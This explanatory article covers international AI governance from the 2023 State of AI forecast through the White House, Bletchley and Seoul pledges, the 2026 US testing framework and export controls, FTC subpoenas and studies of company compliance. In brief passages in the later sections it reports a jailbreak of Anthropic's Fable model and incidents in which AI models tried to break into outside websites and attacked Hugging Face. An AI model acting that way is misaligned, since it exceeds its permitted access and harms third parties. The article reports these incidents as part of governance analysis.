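# Progress in global AI governance beyond voluntary commitments, and how to measure whether it is limited

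## The 2023 forecast and the pledges it referred to

Global AI governance is the set of rules, agreements and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer artificial intelligence across national borders. *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023), published in October 2023, made ten forecasts for the following twelve months. One of them was, "We see limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments." Air Street Capital, Nathan Benaich's venture capital firm, produces the report, an annual survey of AI research, business, politics and safety.

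On 10 October 2024, Benaich and his colleague Alex Chalmers graded the ten forecasts in *State of AI Report* (2024). They marked the governance forecast "YES", saying that the commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits "remain voluntary and high-level". A longer entry in the same report adds that the summits' work was non-binding and that France wanted to shift the next summit's focus from safety to the benefits of AI. The report's online scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), now shows the forecast as a "Hit".

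Benaich published the forecast before the first two international summits on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, though Britain had already announced the first. The voluntary commitments that existed at the time were mainly those that American companies had made to the White House in the summer of 2023. Benaich had a low opinion of what governments had done so far, and Perrigo (2023), in *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, an article for TIME, quoted the 2023 report on a "lack of concrete progress" towards regulating AI. There were many ideas for new global bodies, which Air Street Press' *Welcome to the State of AI Report* called an "alphabet soup" of acronyms.

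### Promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies agreed to eight commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming. These tests would focus on whether a model could help with biological and chemical weapons, hack, or copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model). They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-made sound and images so that people could recognise them, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The last two commitments, which were looser, were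 to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The scope was narrower than the list suggests. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Where the July text made commitments about particular models, they covered only models more powerful overall than those already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The promises to test and report on models therefore applied to no model that the public could use on the day of the announcement.

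Eight more companies joined on 12 September, and the administration changed the scope for them. The model-specific promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. The new signatories included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The change probably mattered because such firms might never have trained a model stronger than GPT-4, and under the July wording they could then have signed without taking on any testing.

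The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration had consulted 20 other governments, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Japan, and meant to work with allies on an international framework. Three days after the announcement, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published comments by Michael Depp, one of its researchers (CNAS, 2023). Depp said that going further than voluntary frameworks would take action by Congress and international agreement "beyond just principles". Benaich drew much the same contrast in October.

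### Bletchley and Seoul

A declaration is a text that governments endorse politically but that creates no legal duty. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed one at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They defined the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models, along with some narrower systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

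The countries made modest commitments to address the danger. Their agenda was to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them, and to develop risk-based policies in each country, while recognizing that national approaches might differ. They resolved to support an international network of safety research. They only encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate" openness about plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The only item with a date was their intention to meet again in 2024.

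At the same summit, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went a little further. They and leading AI companies agreed a separate statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), on how governments and developers should work together on testing. Benaich and Chalmers describe the companies' part as a voluntary agreement to deepen the access they gave the British government.

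The summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 produced the most specific pledges. Sixteen companies agreed to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and each promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would handle severe risks, before the next summit in France. In outline, the company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds, which are levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced. It explains how it will keep each model below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

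The companies still had plenty of discretion. Each chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". It could withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from disclosure was out of proportion to the benefit for society. It had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in judging its risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so. It could also change its approach later if it gave its reasons publicly.

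Governments also issued their own texts in Seoul. The same ten countries that had joined the testing statement at Bletchley, again with the EU, endorsed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), republished by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A day later, 27 countries and the EU agreed to a ministerial statement about developing shared risk thresholds. The law firm Freshfields noted that China was not among them.

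| Text | Date | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July round | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House commitments, September round | 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States; European Union |
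| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI; South Korea: Naver, Samsung Electronics; United Arab Emirates: G42, Technology Innovation Institute; Canada: Cohere; France: Mistral AI; China: Zhipu.ai |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States; European Union |

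Some of these lists grew afterwards. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, thirteen days after Benaich and Chalmers published their verdict, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 organisations that had made the Seoul commitments. The companies' frameworks were not due until the French summit of February 2025, after the forecast's year had ended, so no company had missed the deadline by October 2024.

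It is not quite clear which Seoul text the verdict rests on. The one-line reason uses the word "commitments", which appears in the title of the sixteen companies' pledge. But the longer entry by Benaich and Chalmers describes only the governments' declaration, as an agreement to develop governance frameworks that work together across borders.

### What a signer risked, and what a treaty adds

None of these texts appointed anyone to check on the signers, set a penalty or created a way to complain, so a signer who did nothing faced few consequences. The news site FedScoop wrote that the White House pledges "did not legally bind companies to specific goals". A company that ignored them risked bad publicity, worse relations with officials and perhaps a stronger case for legislation. The Seoul commitments were easier to check informally, since anyone could see whether a company had published a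 framework by the deadline, but the text provided for no response if it had not. The Bletchley Declaration likewise provided for no response if a government endorsed it and then changed nothing at home.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of four developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the early access to models that they had agreed to at Bletchley. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

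A treaty, by contrast, is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds its parties under international law. A state usually signs a treaty first to endorse the text, then ratifies it to consent to be bound, which in many states requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, so it can spend years with many signatures and no binding effect. Governments that endorse a declaration skip these steps, which helps to explain how 28 of them could agree on one during a two-day summit.

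The distinction matters for the grade Benaich and Chalmers published in October 2024, because a treaty on AI already existed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, had opened a binding convention on AI for signature five weeks earlier, on 5 September. The convention was not yet in force when they published the grade, and they did not mention it in their one-line reason or their longer entry.

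### Four words without a definition

Benaich did not define the forecast's terms "voluntary", "global", "progress" or "limited". Whether that convention, or anything else governments did that year, should have counted against the forecast depends on what those terms mean.

Even "voluntary", which looks like the plainest of the four terms, is hard to apply, because a pledge can start out voluntary and become law. Benaich and Chalmers write that the White House decided to make the July pledges binding through an executive order, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers who had used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, slightly more than went into GPT-4, to notify the federal government and share safety test results before release. It covered part of what the companies had promised, applied in one country, and could be revoked by a later president.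 Benaich and Chalmers also report that the new British government had signalled plans for a law to codify the access promises from Bletchley. A reader could call either of these a move beyond voluntary commitments, or say that neither is relevant to global governance.

The word "high-level" also makes the phrase hard to interpret. A high-level commitment is one made in general terms, and the Seoul commitments, which set a deadline for publishing a document, are more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. If going "beyond high-level voluntary commitments" only requires greater precision, the companies had made some progress by May 2024, but if it requires legal force, the Seoul commitments fall short however exact their wording.

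The texts in the table differ in how global they are. The Bletchley Declaration has the widest membership, including China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya, but commits them to the least. The Seoul Declaration has ten countries, nearly all of them rich democracies. The signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments include two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, but companies cannot commit their governments. Benaich and Chalmers seem to have excluded national and regional law from global governance. They wrote in their summary of the year that global efforts stalled while national and regional laws advanced, and they counted the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, among those laws. Benaich may have separated the two from the beginning, since the forecasts that Perrigo listed a day before publication included another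 one, that the AI Act would not be widely adopted as a model for regulation elsewhere. That forecast is not among the ten that Benaich and Chalmers graded.

People who took part in the Seoul summit saw progress there. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, spoke of "concrete progress", which Benaich had found lacking seven months earlier. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, called the commitments a historic step forward for international governance and expected them to speed up the creation of shared standards. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, also saw an important step, but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. These quotations come from a government press release,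 which is a reason to discount them. Still, the disagreement with Benaich and Chalmers is mostly about what counts as progress, rather than about the facts. Garfinkel counted a new agreement and the standards that might follow from it, while Benaich and Chalmers asked whether anything had become binding. Another possible measure is whether companies had changed how they build and release models.

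Benaich attached no number or event to "limited". An outsider with access to the facts could check other forecasts on the same list, such as that a group would spend more than $1 billion to train a single model, or that a British or American regulator would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. There is no comparable test for how many states would have had to sign something, or what it would have had to require of them, before progress stopped being limited. The lower bound is also unclear. If governments had achieved nothing in those twelve months, a strict reader could have marked the forecast wrong, because no progress is less than limited progress, though most people would have called it right.

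## What separates a voluntary commitment from a binding one

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no law obliges it to make or keep. This yes-or-no definition works for the Bletchley Declaration, but it is less helpful for a pledge that a president later turns into a reporting rule, or for a programme that companies may legally refuse to join but are afraid to refuse. Scholars of international relations had the same difficulty classifying agreements between states, and five of them proposed treating legal force as a matter of degree.

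### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, rate an agreement on three scales. Obligation is how far the agreement legally binds its parties, subjecting their conduct to the general rules and procedures of international law, and often of domestic law. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define what they require, permit or forbid. Delegation is how much authority the parties give others to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

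The strongest obligation is an unconditional duty, in language that shows an intent to be bound. Duties with escape clauses rank lower, followed by exhortations and recommendations, and then by texts whose drafters expressly deny that they are making law. Precision ranges from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to wording so loose that nobody can tell whether a party is complying. Delegation has two scales. The one for disputes descends from courts through arbitration and mediation to political bargaining, and the one for making and applying rules descends from binding regulations with central enforcement to a forum used only for talks.

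An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but governments wrote most of its commitments in general terms, so it had high obligation and low precision. Agenda 21, the plan for sustainable development that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, had elaborate norms on many subjects but no legal force. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority. Abbott and colleagues also list bodies such as the World Bank, to which states have delegated a fair amount of authority under loose rules of low obligation.

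*The Concept of International Delegation* notes that greater precision can reduce delegation. When governments negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States asked for clear, specific definitions of each crime because it wanted to leave the court less to decide.

The scales describe the form of an agreement, not how demanding it is or whether anyone obeys it. A declaration could have the same content as a treaty. A precise rule is also not always stricter than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour and understand "drive slowly" to mean ten miles an hour less than usual. They would slow down for that instruction but not for a speed limit of 55.

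Vagueness matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. Domestic courts can clarify a loose standard such as "due care" over time, but in most areas of international relations the parties interpret loose rules for themselves. The Seoul commitments have this weakness, since each company chooses its own risk thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

In Benaich's phrase "high-level voluntary commitments", "high-level" refers to the precision scale and "voluntary" to the obligation scale. Neither word covers delegation, although an agreement that let an outside body inspect companies' models would probably change more than a carefully worded one without inspections.

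### Soft law as a choice and as a first step

Scholars call an agreement soft law if it is weak on one or more of the scales. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that governments often have good reasons to prefer soft law. It is easier to agree on, intrudes less on sovereignty, and helps states with different interests to compromise. It also suits a subject that nobody understands well yet, because governments can revise their approach as they learn without breaking a treaty. These reasons all applied to AI in 2023, when 28 governments with very different politics tried to describe a danger that most of them had only begun to study. Guzman and Meyer (2010) add in *International Soft Law* that states may also choose soft law to limit what they lose when someone violates the agreement.

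The more ambitious claim is that soft law leads to hard law. The standard example is the protection of the ozone layer, where governments adopted the vague Vienna Convention and two years later agreed on precise and elaborate limits in the Montreal Protocol. They later added a procedure for handling non-compliance. Human rights law followed a similar path, from the explicitly aspirational Universal Declaration of 1948 to a binding covenant on civil and political rights. Even without a later treaty, a declaration can change what governments expect of one another, and those expectations may eventually become customary law.

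These precedents support the AI pledges less than they seem to. The ozone regime began with a binding treaty and mainly became more precise, so it is not an example of a voluntary promise acquiring legal force. The human rights example is closer to Bletchley, but governments took 18 years to get from the declaration to the covenant.

Some regimes do not harden. Abbott and colleagues cite the whaling regime, whose substance changed while its level of legalization stayed roughly constant, and the move from fixed to floating exchange rates, in which legalization declined. They take no position on whether international rules tend to harden over time. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, argue that hard and soft law can work against each other, and object to the assumption that they are always complementary. Guzman and Meyer's reason for choosing soft law also suggests that it may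 not harden, because a government that wants to limit its losses from violations will still want to do so ten years later.

American AI policy has moved from voluntary commitments to a binding rule and back. Companies made voluntary pledges in July 2023, and a legal duty to report grew out of them under President Biden's order that October. President Trump later rescinded the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the reporting duty ended with it.

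### The June 2026 framework and the export-control order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the Trump administration began to consider testing such models before release. Early drafts of an executive order would have given the government 90 days of access. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, people in the industry and some of the president's advisers lobbied against the drafts, and the order Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to at most 30 days.

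The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design what it calls a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) first uses classified tests to decide how strong a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with the government. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

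That disclaimer puts the framework at the bottom of the obligation scale. It may also have been legally necessary. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have required a licence without using an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress.

Ten days later, the administration did use an existing power. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

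According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that the evidence was a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

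The government has not published the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company, in a private letter, that it needs a licence for any activity the department thinks may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has fairly often sent such letters, naming particular customers, to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

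The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters story, quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models". *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that Lutnick also wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

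OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a think tank sharply critical of Trump, which published his case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps add up to one because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic and will now treat a government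 request as an order.

Opponents of heavy regulation reached the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the events of June as confirmation of its writer's argument, made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme was really compulsory.

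The label was literally correct for two models for 18 days, since Lutnick's letter confirms that Anthropic needed a licence to export them. It is harder to defend as a description of the framework itself. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, and the framework did not yet exist. The export-control order is therefore poor evidence that the administration punishes companies for declining to take part. But it shows that a company can cooperate and still lose its product overnight, which may be an even stronger reason to get approval in advance. The GPT-5.6 episode fits Conner's argument better, because OpenAI changed its launch in response to a request alone.

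A licensing system normally also has rules about who needs a licence and how to get one. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach in June as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that outsiders do not know what standards it contains, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. Altman did disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement they had reached in September. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework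 prevents companies from sharing models with other governments, which would matter a good deal for international testing.

The best test of whether the review is voluntary would be a company that skipped it, released a covered model and faced no consequences. Because participation is confidential, outsiders might not know if that happened. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but whether it applies to the other developers is still a guess. The episode also shows a limit of the three scales. They rate one instrument at a time, but a company has to consider everything the same government could do to it.

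### When breaking a promise breaks the law

Consumer-protection law can attach legal consequences to a promise that a company made freely. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. Broadly, a practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Even if no law requires a developer to promise that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, the FTC could argue that the developer deceived customers if it falsely told them that it did. A practice can also be unfair without any promise, if it causes substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data.

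The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation in late September. In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI legally binding demands for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had tried to get into outside websites, and in July OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also reportedly planned to make senior executives testify under oath.

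The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies told the public with what they did. But The News reports that the FTC is also focusing on whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behaviour, which is closer to unfairness and would apply even to a company that had promised nothing. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct AI agents in cybersecurity tests that end in real hacks. This liability would not depend on a promise either.

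So far the inquiries have established that the FTC considers AI safety incidents within its remit and can compel the companies to hand over records about them, but not that anyone broke the law. When the agency confirmed the investigation, it had not said whether it had found a violation or what enforcement might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The FTC also has not announced that it is treating the White House or Seoul pledges as claims made to consumers, and a company could answer that it made them to governments. Eight state attorneys general went further in October and sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, but their case concerns young users and mental health (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

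Even a successful case would cover only some promises. The FTC would have to show that a claim was false or misleading, which is much easier for "we published a safety report for this model" than for "we prioritise research on societal risks". Companies that expect enforcement therefore have a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. A company can also withdraw a promise openly before acting against it, and the Seoul text allows signers to change their approach if they explain why. Where the law does apply, though, it provides the obligation and the outside enforcer that the pledges lack.

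### AI instruments on the three scales

Such ratings depend on judgment. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, assessed six AI governance arrangements on criteria from political theory and warned that another analyst could reasonably rate borderline cases differently. Abbott and colleagues likewise accept that nobody can fully measure any of their three scales. They designed the scales for international agreements, although they treat a domestic statute as the model of hard law. Applying the scales to company pledges and American orders therefore goes somewhat beyond their intended use.

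| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Low: no legal duty to keep them, though consumer law may cover false claims to customers | Low to moderate: names the dangers to test for, but sets no standard for passing | Low: nobody has authority to check |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Low: governments gave only political endorsement | Low: general aims, and one dated item, a further meeting | Low: a forum for talks |
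| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | Low: a company that breaks them breaches no treaty or statute | Moderate: a deadline for publishing a framework, but companies set their own thresholds | Low: each company judges itself |
| US framework for pre-release access, 2026 | Low on paper: the order rules out mandatory licensing; possibly higher in practice | Low for outsiders: the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished | Moderate: the NSA director decides which models it covers |
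| Export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | High: Anthropic had to comply at once | Moderate: clear about who lost access, unclear about what would restore it | High: the Commerce Department imposed, applied and lifted it |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | High, but only for states that ratify it and once it is in force | Low: broad principles, with each state choosing its own measures | Low: the parties meet and report, with no court of their own |
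| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Low to moderate: signing is optional, but signers use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act | Moderate to high: detailed measures for testing and reporting | Moderate: the European Commission monitors signers |

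## Whether AI companies kept their voluntary pledges

No official body checks whether companies kept the White House or Seoul pledges, so academics and campaign groups have tried to find out, mainly from what the companies publish about themselves.

### The White House commitments

In the most detailed check so far, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the pledge, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. For each question, a company scored one if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every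 question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest with 4 (13.3%).

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
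| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7% each, but its charts give them higher scores. The table uses the chart scores because only those are consistent with the averages.

The July signers had slightly longer to publish documents, but both groups had more than 15 months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. Signing early probably mattered little in itself. Six of the seven July signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six average 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, is not a member and scored below the September average. The researchers also accepted membership as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information, but two points out of 30 explain only a small part of the gap.

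The differences between commitments are as large as those between companies.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Prioritise research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Build AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
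| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |

The top score is misleading because the researchers gave full marks by default to half of the companies, which made no models that produce sound or images. The other eight averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Companies showed the least evidence of protecting model weights. The average score is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which does not appear to develop frontier models. Palantir gets all three points by default in the detailed tables, but is one of 11 companies with zero in the abstract. Excluding Palantir's three default points and the 32 for sound and images, the companies earned about 50% of the remaining points.

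Companies scored even lower on some individual indicators. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger in the pledge, and only they had a lasting arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models.

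### One indicator from pledge to score

In the fourth commitment, companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues made the second option an indicator. To earn the point, a company had to have extended an existing programme to AI, for instance by adding parts of its main model or new kinds of vulnerability.

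Google had extended its programme to pay for reports of attacks specific to generative AI, so it got the point. Apple had extended its programme only to the cloud computing system that supports its AI features, so it got zero. Salesforce cited its bounty programme, which it described as a defence against AI-powered attacks, as proof that it had kept the commitment. It got zero because it did not specify that the programme covered its own AI systems.

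This example also shows a flaw in the scoring. The commitment offers two alternatives, but the researchers made each a separate indicator. Google did one of the two, which is all the commitment requires, but scored 50%, as did Adobe, Amazon, Meta and Inflection. If either alternative had been enough, eight of the 16 companies would have kept the commitment in full, and the average score would have been 50% instead of 34%.

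### The limits of public evidence

The study's main limitation is that it scores what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, so a zero on any other commitment means the researchers found no public evidence, and the company may still have kept the commitment. This matters most for model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help someone steal the weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company showed evidence for each of the three indicators on weights.

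The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did other things that undermined that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers did not use news reports or leaks, so a company could earn a point with an untrue statement.

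Wang and colleagues name the pledges' ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement between the two scorers, who initially agreed on 75.6% of the pairs. The paper calls this agreement substantial, though two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues also ask what would count as enough progress on "advancing privacy" and question whether commitments this general mean anything.

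Earlier reporting reached a similar conclusion. Wang and colleagues describe an MIT Technology Review article by Melissa Heikkilä, who asked the seven July signers a year later what they had done. Six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, and less on sharing information and on public and third-party reporting.

Neither check shows how much the pledges changed what companies did. A company can score well by doing what it would have done anyway, so high compliance may only mean that the pledge required little change. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signers publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to address this problem.

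### Safety frameworks after Seoul

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks which of the 20 companies that eventually made the Seoul commitments have published the safety framework they promised. Twelve have: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

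METR's list is undated, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same total for November 2025, when eight of the 20 signers had not kept their pledge. Those eight include all three Chinese signers, which weakens the claim that the Seoul commitments reached beyond the West.

At least two of the 12 companies missed the deadline of the February 2025 Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by then. According to *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025), it promised a final version by 10 May and missed that date too. Nvidia had published nothing when METR compiled an earlier version of its list, which included xAI's draft. Nvidia's delay is more excusable, because the UK Government added it and the other later signers to its official list only on 7 February, a few days before the summit.

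The deadline seems to have had an effect, since companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that some companies began publishing such documents in September 2023, so they were already doing what they later promised in Seoul. Some of the 2025 announcements might also have happened without the pledge, because the EU was preparing rules that would require similar documents. Still, the timing is better evidence of changed behaviour than anything in the White House study.

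Reviewers have been much less impressed by the frameworks' contents. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded a week after the Paris summit that most of the 16 original signers had not fully met the pledge. It counted Meta among them, even though Meta had published a framework.

The most thorough review is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. It graded the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

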